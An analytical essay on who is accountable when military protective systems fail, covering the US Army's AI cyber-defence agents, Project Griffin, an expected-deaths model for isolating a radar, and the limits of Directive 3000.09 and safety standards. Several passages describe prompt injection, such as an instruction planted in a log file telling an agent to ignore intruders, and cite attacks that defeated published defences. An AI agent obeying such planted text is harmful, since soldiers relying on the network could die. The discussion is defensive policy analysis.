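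In the second case, a Russian strike in November 2025 hit an award ceremony in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region, killing 12 soldiers and seven civilians. Denisova (2025) reports in *Ukrainian commander charged with negligence after Russia hits military award ceremony* that the authorities charged a battalion commander with negligence for holding the ceremony despite a ban. A charge isn't a conviction, but a Ukrainian court doesn't need to know how Russia found the ceremony to establish whether he held it despite a ban.

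### Why proof is so rare

Each side usually holds only part of the evidence. The defenders have the infected phone, if it survived the strike, and the attackers have the records of why they fired there. Ukraine won't tell Russia which leak it exploited, because Russia would then close it. Russia has good reason to hide its failures. The records might come out after the war, but that can take decades, as it did with HMS Sheffield.

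Several causes also tend to operate at once. Suppose that phone signals and a local spotter both revealed the school at Makiivka, that the Ukrainians relied on both, and that either would have been enough. Then removing only one would not have prevented the strike. Both are still causes under Porter and colleagues' test, so the person who let the phones reveal the location can't excuse himself by blaming the spotter. If a cause had to make the difference by itself, neither would have caused the deaths, which seems wrong.

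But the difference matters to an army deciding how to save lives. If the spotter alone was enough to guide the strike at Makiivka, a perfect phone ban would have saved nobody there. Dispersing the troops would have saved most of them either way.

An army could learn more by comparing many units than by investigating a single strike. For example, over the same months in one sector, the enemy might destroy 25 of 100 guns whose crews have infected phones and 15 of 100 similar guns whose crews don't. If the groups are otherwise alike and the gap isn't due to chance, the spyware accounts for about ten of the 25 losses. The expected-deaths calculation requires this kind of figure, which CrowdStrike didn't have because it didn't know which crews had infected phones.

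Even then, nobody could identify the ten guns lost because of the spyware. For any one of the 25, the chance that the spyware made the difference is ten in 25, or 40%. A civil court that requires a claim to be more likely true than not would therefore reject every family's claim, even though the spyware would have caused the loss of ten crews. A criminal court would require far more certainty.

Blame for a particular death will therefore seldom rest on solid proof, and people should be suspicious when an official assigns blame quickly. But someone can still be at fault. A commander who knew that infected apps were circulating and let his gunners download them risked their lives, even if the enemy never read their messages, and armies already hold sentries at fault for sleeping on duty even if no attack comes.

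Judging the conduct rather than the outcome is difficult because the seriousness of a lapse depends partly on how many deaths it could be expected to cause. Without figures from real wars, a court can't easily tell a careless act that endangered a whole battery from one that endangered hardly anyone, and an army can't easily tell how much to spend on preventing either.

If an AI that guards phones or networks kept a full record of what it checked, what it let through and when, investigators could establish whether the enemy had access, which nobody managed to do for the gunners' phones. They would still need the enemy's records, or a careful comparison between units, to find out whether anyone died because of that access.

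## AI agents defending US Army networks

The AI agents at US Army Cyber Command are probably the closest existing example of an AI in charge of a protective system. The command defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, and its agents search the Army's part of the Pentagon's network for intruders every day.

Some of the systems that AI agents might guard matter a great deal to soldiers' survival. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes an exercise in which a Cyber Protection Team, a unit of soldiers who hunt for intruders and secure networks, trained to defend the systems behind airfields, supply and medical facilities. The team used AI to organise data and help draft plans, and soldiers checked everything the AI produced. The command now wants agents to do more of the protecting themselves.

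### Task Force Lexington

The command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build the agents. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026), the task force had about eight to ten members in August. Each agent does a job a person would otherwise do, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who looks for signs of an intruder on individual computers). By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", and other agents simulated attacks to test the network's defences.

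In October the head of the command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told an Army conference that the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents start in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and people let them onto the real network later, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Eubank said none of them "have strayed to this point". That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that behaves as intended can still miss an intruder.

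In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), Eubank compares the agents to new soldiers. He says each agent has a job qualification record, trains to the human standard and goes on a mission with a person watching. When it makes a mistake, it goes back for retraining.

This seems a sensible way to start, but a test designed for people may leave out mistakes that people rarely make. A human analyst who found an instruction in a log file to ignore all intruders would become suspicious, but an agent built on a language model might obey it. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point call this trick, known as prompt injection, the foremost unsolved problem in the security of advanced models. They cite a 2025 paper in which attacks got past 12 published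 defences with success rates above 90%.

American officials have also started calling such systems "super intelligence", or SI. President Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term in official documents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. Officials use it to mean AI in general, though elsewhere it usually means an AI far more capable than any human. In August Eubank said the command had deliberately avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost, so its AI was not the most capable available.

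### What "a human in the loop" covers

Eubank said in October that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk (2026). "Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves the system's actions. But he also said that every team of agents checks in with its human team daily and the people check the agents' work. If an agent acts at midnight and somebody reviews the action at nine, the reviewer is inspecting the action rather than approving it. In August he had described people as "in and on the loop", and "on the loop" normally means that people supervise the system.

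The difference hardly matters while an agent only reads logs, which does no damage, but it matters once people act on the agent's conclusions. If an agent wrongly reports at midnight that the convoy planners' computers are clean, a careful analyst may find the mistake only after the trucks have left at dawn.

The agents' speed also makes thorough checking impossible. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that, according to Eubank, an agent could do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so an officer would need two and a half days to redo just 2% of the work by hand, and by then the agent could have finished another six months' worth. The officer can only check a sample, or check the conclusions without redoing the work behind them.

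Other tools are changing analysts' work in the same way. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) quotes an Army captain who says that one of them, NimbusAI, lets soldiers assess threats the software has already identified instead of digging through data to find them. This saves a lot of time, but a soldier who sees only what the software flagged won't notice what it missed. People weren't noticing most of it before, either. Captain Zachary Szewczyk, an Army cyber analyst, wrote for the Modern War Institute that he had access to hundreds of billions of new records a day, and that a single vague alert could take hours to investigate.

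A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do on its own. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025) describes an AI Governance Board at the command, presumably the same one, that began by overseeing a program for reviewing documents. Letting an agent cut computers off from a network is a much more serious decision, and the board's judgment matters more because the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons exempts cyber systems.

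"We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," Eubank said in August. An agent seems unable to assume risk, since nothing happens to it if it is wrong. The people who rely on the network bear the risk. If the board allows an agent to isolate computers on its own, the board accepts in advance, on those people's behalf, the risk of every mistake the agent makes in doing so. In terms of role responsibility, the agent then has the task, and the board's members have taken on a duty to know what it involves.

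### Project Griffin

The Army is already paying for software that would both search and act. The idea developed around a wargame in which executives from 14 technology firms discussed a Pacific crisis set in 2027. An enemy's AI attacked Army networks in waves and adapted faster than people could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that Eubank thought it unrealistic to tell people to "patch faster" in such a war. His view is close to The Cipher Brief's argument for speed.

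In August the Army asked companies to build an agent system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON, under the name Project Griffin. Based on the summary in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, it would work roughly like this:

1. IRON takes in alerts from the Army's existing security sensors.
2. It judges whether each alert is a genuine threat or a false alarm.
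3. If the evidence passes a set threshold, it orders other security tools to act, for example by isolating a computer or blocking traffic.
4. It writes a service ticket for every action it takes.

Administrators must be able to set and adjust the thresholds, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). They would also have a "master kill switch" to stop some pending actions within seconds, and an "undo" function to reverse actions IRON has already ordered.

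Like human approval, these controls help with false alarms much more than with missed threats. Even after a false alarm, undoing the AI's action can't recover the minutes when the connection was down, which may have been all the warning time the troops had.

The Army received 108 proposals in a week and cut them to ten, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. In late October it announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* puts the two awards at a combined $2.6 million, which funds only a pilot. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reports that the project's manager, Colonel David Bergmann, praised the private sector's innovation in "superintelligence".

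The software's level of autonomy is still undecided. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says it will respond either within limits that a human operator sets or together with an operator. In August he added that it might respond autonomously in the future. Discussing Griffin in October, Eubank asked whether people are ready to let an agent act at all.

Some people in the command seem to be going ahead without waiting for the answer. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes another of the command's projects, an attacking agent that would copy itself between enemy computers and then delete itself. According to the project's web page, the agent must "operate with minimal human oversight". Nobody outside the command seems to know whether a working version exists.

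### A NATO design for machines that nobody can reach

People can at least watch the Army's agents for now, because the agents work on a network that the command can reach. A NATO research group that started in 2016 was interested in places where this isn't possible. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) describes isolated vehicles, sensors and weapons that security staff can't easily get to, and attacks too fast for people to answer.

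The group's design, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), assumes that enemy malware will get into friendly command networks and computerised weapons. To fight it, the group wanted "artificial cyber hunters" that could move through those networks and act largely on their own. A later overview, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), calls the agent "a doer, not merely a watcher".

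On a radar truck that has lost its radio link, such an agent would first have to use the truck's own logs and network traffic to work out whether odd behaviour comes from an intruder, a fault or a soldier who has plugged in the wrong cable. It would then have to predict how each possible response would affect the intruder and the radar, choose one, carry it out and check whether it worked.

While the link is up, the agent could propose a response and wait for an analyst to approve it. The designers must have decided beforehand whether it acts alone or does nothing if the link fails. Doing nothing also carries risk, because the malware keeps running.

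An agent that acts can also damage its own side. The 2023 overview describes concerns about risk and trust as inevitable with this technology. Dotterrer and colleagues warn that a wrong defensive action may disrupt friendly systems or open gaps for an enemy, and that operators often can't tell why agents trained by trial and error did what they did. A commander would therefore want to know in advance when the agent will disconnect a system.

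### Isolate the radar or leave it connected?

Suppose an agent guards the computer that passes a radar's warnings to a base. It detects an account logging in from an unfamiliar machine and estimates a 0.3 probability that the user is an intruder. It can isolate the computer, which stops the radar's warnings from reaching the base, or leave it connected.

Let *p* be the probability of an intrusion. Let *F* be the expected deaths from cutting off a healthy radar, and *M* the expected deaths from leaving a real intruder connected. The expected cost of each choice is then:

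leaving it connected: *p* × *M*

isolating it: (1 − *p*) × *F*

Isolating is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. Rearranging this gives a simple rule, which is to isolate when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The numbers below are invented. *M* is 0.5 in both columns, because an intruder who gets in on a quiet night can wait for the next attack.

| | During an air attack | On a quiet night |
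|---|---|---|
| *F*, deaths from cutting off a healthy radar | 2 | 0.01 |
| *M*, deaths from leaving an intruder | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Isolate if *p* is above | 0.8 | about 0.02 |
| Expected deaths from isolating at *p* = 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.007 |
| Expected deaths from leaving at *p* = 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Better choice | Leave it connected | Isolate it |

The right response to the same alert is to leave the radar connected during the attack but isolate it on the quiet night. Isolating it during the attack leads to about nine times as many deaths as leaving it connected, while leaving it connected on the quiet night leads to about 21 times as many as isolating it.

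If the agent isolates the radar during an air attack, the base loses its warnings and two people die, whether or not the intruder is real. *M* therefore has to be the extra deaths from leaving a real intruder in, compared with isolating him. An *M* of 0.5 during the attack means that he would cause 2.5 deaths if he stayed connected, perhaps by silencing the alarm and also misdirecting the base's guns.

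Suppose the intruder is only copying files, and that this would lead to an expected 0.5 deaths in total, while losing the radar would lead to two. The agent should then leave the radar connected at least until the attack is over, even if it is certain that an enemy is inside. This would save lives, although knowingly letting a spy stay sounds negligent.

The choice also doesn't have to be final. Suppose an analyst can find out in ten minutes whether there is an intruder, and an intruder does a tenth of his damage in that time. During the air attack, leaving the radar connected and calling the analyst results in 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015, expected deaths, a tenth as many as leaving it connected without calling. On the quiet night, waiting for the analyst also results in 0.015 expected deaths, about twice as many as isolating the radar first and asking afterwards.

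For a radar like this one, human approval is worth most in the middle of a battle, which is also when analysts are busiest and links fail. But Army officials are leaning the other way. After the wargame, Pugh suggested that the Army might have "a different risk appetite" in a conflict and involve people less. That makes sense if attacks arrive by the thousand, because nobody could answer every approval request. War can also make intruders deadlier. If *M* rose to six while *F* stayed at two, the threshold would fall to 0.25 and the agent should isolate at 0.3 after all. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *M* to *F*, so knowing that there is a war isn't enough to set it.

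### What the agent must know about the battle

Hardly any of this information is on the computer that the agent guards. Even with complete data on logins and malware, the agent can't choose correctly without information on whether missiles are in the air and which other sensors are covering the sky. If a second radar covers the same direction, *F* during the attack might fall from two to 0.1. The threshold would then be about 0.17, and the agent should isolate at 0.3 even with missiles on the way.

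Each copy of the agent also needs information about the other copies. Suppose ten radars cover a region, and cutting off any one is nearly harmless because the other nine still work. A faulty software update then triggers the same alert on all ten. If each copy follows the rule and cuts off its own radar on the assumption that the other nine still work, together they will switch off the region's entire warning system.

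An officer could tell the agent when an attack begins. This would be simple, but people forget to change settings, and on USS Stark the captain and his watch officers didn't agree about the ship's state of alert. The agent therefore needs a default for when nobody has told it anything. With the numbers in the table, wrongly isolating the radar during an attack causes 1.25 more deaths than leaving it connected, while wrongly leaving it connected on a quiet night causes about 0.14 more than isolating it. Most nights are quiet, however, and if fewer than about one alert in ten comes during an attack, isolating by default loses fewer lives on average.

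A default response that works best on average may be wrong against an enemy who knows it, because the average assumes that alerts come at random. The enemy could trigger an alert with a deliberately clumsy login just before launching missiles, and the agent would shut off the base's radar without the enemy having to break into it. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, has a similar worry about Griffin, that adversaries will attack the agents themselves. An agent probably shouldn't treat an alert as ordinary if it arrives when losing the radar would do the most harm.

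Giving the agent live information about the battle, the obvious solution, creates a new danger. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a warning from Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom, that an AI can combine harmless-looking records to reveal a secret that none of them contains. In his example, maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans together show which units will soon be in trouble. An agent that can calculate *F* for every radar holds information even more useful to an enemy, because it shows where losing one computer would kill the most people.

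A compromise might be to send the agent only the threshold. An air-defence headquarters that already knows where the troops and radars are could do the calculation and send a single number, such as 0.8, for each computer. An attacker could still learn something from the number, and it would go out of date if the link failed. But the agent would hold much less information worth stealing, and an identifiable officer would have set the threshold. Griffin's adjustable thresholds could presumably work this way, provided that the people who adjust them talk to the air-defence staff. A network administrator who picks 0.5 because it sounds moderate will be wrong in both columns of the table. On a quiet night, the agent will ignore a 0.3 alert that it should act on, and during an attack it will cut off the radar at 0.6, when it should wait for 0.8.

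### How often the agents are wrong

The rule depends on an accurate value for *p*, and the Army doesn't appear to have published error rates for the Lexington agents or for anything built under Griffin. Officials have mostly talked about speed. An agent that a Pentagon team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one piece of cyber work from 100 hours to 15. A commander can't learn from that figure, or from Eubank's two days, how often the work was right.

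The closest thing to an error rate is the detection rate for Panoptic Junction, a monitoring platform at the command that detects threats but doesn't respond to them. Roman reports that the prototype had an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity, and Pugh put the rate at roughly 90% in October 2026. If Roman's figure is the share of intrusions detected, the prototype missed 13 of every 100.

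The figure also doesn't give *p*, which depends on the false-alarm rate, and neither of them reports one. Suppose 100 of 100,000 computers have an intruder, and the platform catches 87 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy machines, that adds 999 alerts, and 8% of all alerts are real. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, about 47% are real. Either percentage would be high enough to justify isolating the radar's computer on the quiet night, but too low during the air attack. But if the Army isolated every machine with an alert, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean cutting off nearly a thousand healthy computers to stop 87 intruders, and soldiers would soon look for ways around the isolation.

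Sandbox tests may also overstate how well the agents perform. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that popular training simulators assume complete information about the network, whereas real defenders see only part of it, often late. Many such agents also need retraining when they move to a network with a different layout, which is a serious weakness in an army whose field networks change whenever a unit moves. These criticisms mainly concern agents that learn by trial and error in simulations. The Lexington agents may work differently, but that would be a reason to measure them on real networks rather than assume they are better.

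To check an agent's probabilities, somebody would have to collect, say, 100 alerts that it rated at 0.3 and see whether about 30 were real intrusions. Real intrusions into a radar's computer are presumably too rare to provide enough alerts, so the Army would have to stage some. The command's attacking agents could do this with little effort, although an agent that learns to spot the Army's own attackers may still miss a foreign one.

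Griffin's records would help investigators find only some of IRON's errors. The Army wants a ticket for every action IRON takes, so investigators could count the healthy computers it cut off. But if IRON examines an intruder and does nothing, there may be no ticket. These missed intrusions are the errors most likely to get soldiers killed, and they will be the hardest to count unless the Army also requires IRON to log the alerts it dismisses.

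## Rules that stop at weapons: Directive 3000.09 and the law of war

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous machines. It doesn't apply to network defence, so it wouldn't require the Army to log the alerts that IRON dismisses. The directive sets fairly demanding rules for weapons that choose their own targets, and the law of war also has many rules about weapons. But little in either applies to a machine whose failure lets an enemy kill the soldiers it was protecting.

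### What the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and to their use of "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force". Kinetic force is physical, such as a bullet's impact, and non-kinetic force includes jamming. The directive doesn't apply to "cyberspace capabilities", "unarmed platforms" or any system that isn't a weapon system.

So whether the directive applies to a machine depends on whether it is a weapon or part of one, not on whether it can kill. An automatic jammer that brings down enemy drones can be covered if the Pentagon classes it as a weapon, even though it couldn't hurt anybody directly. A radar that guards a sleeping base is not covered. Patriot's tracking software is covered because it is part of a weapon. If engineers moved the same software to a trailer with a siren and no launchers, the directive would stop applying,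 even though a missile the software missed would kill the same people.

A system outside the directive is exempt from many requirements. Developers of autonomous weapons must test them realistically against enemies who adapt, test them again after changes, and watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. Operators must get clear information about the system's status. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and from a similar panel before fielding. The rule about status would have been useful on the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003, whose crew didn't know that their transponder had failed, but the directive doesn't cover transponders because they aren't weapons.

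Even for weapons, the directive mainly addresses false alarms. Its stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks the operators didn't intend. The loss of the Tornado fits that description, but at Dhahran Patriot failed by not engaging anything. The directive's general requirement that weapons work as expected would still cover a fault like the clock error.

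The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on what the human operator does when a weapon selects and engages targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A network guard doesn't select or engage targets in this sense, so it fits none of the categories, however independently it works.

### Why cyber systems were left out

The directive doesn't explain why it excludes cyber systems, but Scharre does in his book *Army of None* (2018). He led the working group that drafted the first version in 2012, and later assessed the revised text in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023). He recalls that the group expected to have enough trouble agreeing on any policy about autonomy, and that including cyber operations would have involved so many more offices that the group would probably have finished nothing. He says the group did not consider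 autonomous cyber weapons unimportant.

That exclusion was a sensible way to get a policy written, but it doesn't establish whether network defence is safe to leave alone. The exclusion survived the 2023 revision, which the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz described to Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters as "not a major policy change".

A better argument for the exclusion is that a spam filter is an autonomous cyber capability, and it would be unreasonable to require two under secretaries and a four-star officer to approve each one. A long approval process could also leave networks open to fast attackers. But these reasons only justify exempting most cyber tools. An AI that can disconnect a missile-warning radar is much rarer, and a rule could presumably cover it without covering spam filters.

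Other Pentagon rules do cover protective systems. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and under the first, its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. At least as a matter of policy, this makes a human responsible rather than the AI, but it doesn't specify which human.

A software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 is more specific. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for security or safety. This is a good rule, but it covers only the code AI writes. A person would have to approve an agent's new code to fix a vulnerability in the radar's software, but the instruction doesn't seem to require approval for the agent to disconnect the radar,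 even though that would leave the base without warnings just as bad code would.

A 2021 Pentagon memo also sets out six tenets for responsible AI, which call for real-time monitoring, among other things, but aren't binding. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

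Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, monitoring matters more for a protective system than for most others, because soldiers' complaints will reveal a siren that keeps waking them but not an intruder that nobody noticed. The office that teaches the rest of the Pentagon about the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, so it probably can't check many systems itself.

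### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defense secretary, 90 days to complete it, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version since, so as far as the public can tell, the 2023 exclusions still stand.

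Nothing in the memorandum suggests that they will go. It is mostly about adopting AI faster and doesn't mention the directive's scope. The closest it comes to addressing how much troops rely on protective systems is a requirement that agencies ensure no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that service members "depend on for their missions". An AI guarding a headquarters network would surely qualify.

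The passage on accountability makes commanders answerable for free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but it doesn't mention soldiers who die because an AI missed an intruder.

The memorandum set the same 90-day deadline for a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which include much of the military's computing. For network defence, that policy may matter more than the directive. If it required agencies to work out who could die when an AI fails, it wouldn't matter much that the directive covers only weapons. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the relevant rules may be secret.

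NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress have a different concern about the update, that the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input. A Senate committee has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but they aren't law. The House passed its version of the annual defence bill in July, and Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest over the war with Iran, as War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense* recounts. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use that bill to limit military capabilities that rely on AI, which would include a network guard.

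### Two proposals for new definitions

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the update to change what counts as a weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, they argue that the lethal decision increasingly happens in the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones, though people picture an autonomous weapon as the drone itself. They would count that software as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

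This wouldn't cover a system that only protects, because the test is still about selecting and engaging targets. But one sentence in the paper would extend the directive to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Taken literally, that includes an agent that disconnects a radar before a rocket attack, the convoy software in Iraq, and quite possibly weather forecasting software. Bondar and Mande probably mean software that directs strikes, since they present the sentence as a consequence of their definition. Even the literal reading might not cover the failures most likely to kill soldiers, because an agent that overlooks an intruder hasn't taken any action in the ordinary sense.

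Their proposal would make a difference where one program both protects and attacks. They describe Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and gradually added friend-or-foe identification, secure messaging and live video with AI analysis. If software like this starts to direct strikes by itself, the directive would cover all of it, including the identification function, but would not cover the same function in a separate program. An army could therefore avoid the stricter rules by keeping identification and strike direction in separate programs, even if the gunners relied on the identification just as much.

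Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, by Noah Tan, more modestly proposes that the Pentagon keep its categories and explain them better. For example, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It isn't clear whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one, or whether anyone could hold the commander responsible if it does so unlawfully.

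Tan also asks how the directive treats AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. A clear answer might extend the directive to tools like the convoy software, since choosing a road is part of planning an operation, but probably not to an agent that reads login records.

His most useful point for network defence is that autonomy depends on policy as well as engineering. The Altius drone's maker says it can fly a whole mission under supervision, but an operator reportedly still has to approve each attack. Someone could give the drone more freedom without building anything new. The directive partly guards against this for weapons, since it generally requires senior approval to turn a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. IRON's administrators could make a similar change by lowering a threshold, and the directive wouldn't require them to get approval.

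International talks have the same limit. States in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for over a decade without agreeing on a definition. The talks led up to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Because they concern only lethal weapons, even a binding treaty would presumably not cover an unarmed system that guards a network.

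### Legal reviews and the law of war

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons anyway. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* states that not all cyber capabilities are weapons, and lets each service decide which ones need a review.

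An intrusion detector almost certainly isn't a weapon. "Means of warfare" is broader, and a lawyer could argue that it covers an IFF system that helps a gunner decide whom to shoot. But legal reviewers would look for unlawful effects, such as needless suffering or attacks that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. It is legal to own an unreliable detector, so one that misses half of all intruders could easily pass.

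Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 makes the same distinction. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the information they need, while systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, won't face extensive review. That's reasonable for legal review, because listening for drones with a microphone doesn't violate the law of war. But the distinction shouldn't be used as a guide to safety. The radars at Tower 22 weren't weapons, yet three soldiers died partly because the radars couldn't tell a drone from any other object.

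The law of war has this gap because it developed largely as a set of bargains between enemies. Each side limits what it does to the other's soldiers and to civilians, and expects the same in return. No state needed an agreement with its enemy in order to protect its own troops, because it already had military discipline and an interest in keeping them alive.

Soldiers are also lawful targets unless they are wounded, captured or otherwise out of the fight. An enemy who shells an unwarned barracks therefore usually commits no war crime, and neither does the commander who left it unwarned. The protocol requires states to keep civilians away from military targets as far as feasible, but no similar rule requires them to spread out their soldiers. Crowding one's own troops together isn't a war crime, though the Russian commanders who put a whole battalion into one school at Makiivka may have broken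 their own army's regulations.

There are exceptions. A state must care for its own wounded as well as the enemy's. In 2017 judges at the International Criminal Court ruled, in the case of Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, that the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers can be a war crime even when the victims belong to the perpetrator's own force. But that ruling concerned deliberate abuse. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a classifier's error about a login wouldn't be a war crime even if the law gave soldiers much more protection from their own side.

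States probably should not want to change this. An international rule requiring states to protect their own troops properly would invite the enemy to bring accusations about every lost battle, and the trials would expose how the defences work. Duties to a country's own soldiers fit better in domestic rules, such as those that make it an offence for a sentry to sleep on duty.

### A safety standard that could cover protective systems

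Military Standard 882E, first issued in 2012, is the US method for finding and reducing hazards in military equipment. Directive 3000.09 requires it for autonomous weapons, but engineers can also apply it to equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a forklift.

For most equipment, the standard combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. Engineers can rarely estimate how often a software function will fail, so for software they combine the severity of the possible harm with the amount of control the software has. The result is the software criticality index, a number from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most safety work.

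| Control that the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone to step in and prevent the harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: acts but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: needs a person or another component to complete its command, and has independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
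| 4. Influential: gives operators safety information, but they don't have to act on it to avoid harm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One death and 500 deaths are both classed as catastrophic, while a financial loss of between $100,000 and $1 million is marginal. An AI that isolates computers by itself, with nobody able to stop it, would therefore have an index of 3 on a pay office's network where the worst plausible loss is $500,000, and an index of 1 on a network that carries missile warnings.

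The AI guarding the radar's computer is in the top row, with an index of 1, if it disconnects the computer by itself and nobody can step in before a rocket arrives. If an independent safeguard has time to restore the connection, the AI moves to the second row, but its index is still 1. So where a life is at stake, supervision alone doesn't reduce the safety work. With both human approval and an independent backup, such as a second radar, the index becomes 2, which requires somewhat less safety work.

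Those ratings are for wrongly disconnecting the radar. Missing an intruder needs its own rating, because engineers classify each software function separately. An AI that only reports to an analyst belongs in the second row rather than the fourth if the analyst must act on its alerts at once and nothing else would catch the intruder. The watching function then has an index of 1, even if a person approves every action. A mortar alarm would get the same index for the same reason, which seems right.

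An index of 1 requires engineers to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to run thorough safety tests. Code analysis is of limited use for a neural network, because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training. If engineers leave required work undone at this level, they must treat the remaining risk as high. Pentagon acquisition rules then require the service's top acquisition official to accept that risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a user representative must agree first. For the radar, an identifiable official would have signed for the risk, and someone representing the soldiers at the base would have had a chance to refuse it.

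All of this depends on whether a death caused by the enemy counts as a mishap, which the standard defines as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. Friendly fire fits that definition fairly easily, since the Patriot crew did not intend to kill two British airmen. A rocket attack is harder to fit, because the people who fired the rocket intended to kill, and the military generally reports losses to direct enemy action as combat losses rather than accidents.

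The best argument for counting such deaths as mishaps is that the people who built and ran the radar's defences didn't intend them. A fire alarm that fails is a safety problem even if an arsonist started the fire. The argument against is that thicker armour or a faster truck might have prevented nearly any combat death, so nearly all of them could count as mishaps, and engineers would be doing safety analysis on the whole war.

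Distinguishing limits from defects answers much of this objection. A helmet is defective if it cracks under a bullet it was built to stop, but not if it fails to stop an artillery shell, which is beyond its limits. Patriot's clock error was a defect. An agent is also defective if it ignores intruders because someone planted an instruction to do so in a log file. A detector that misses one intruder in ten may be at the limit of what anyone can build, but somebody still has to tell the soldiers that it misses that many.

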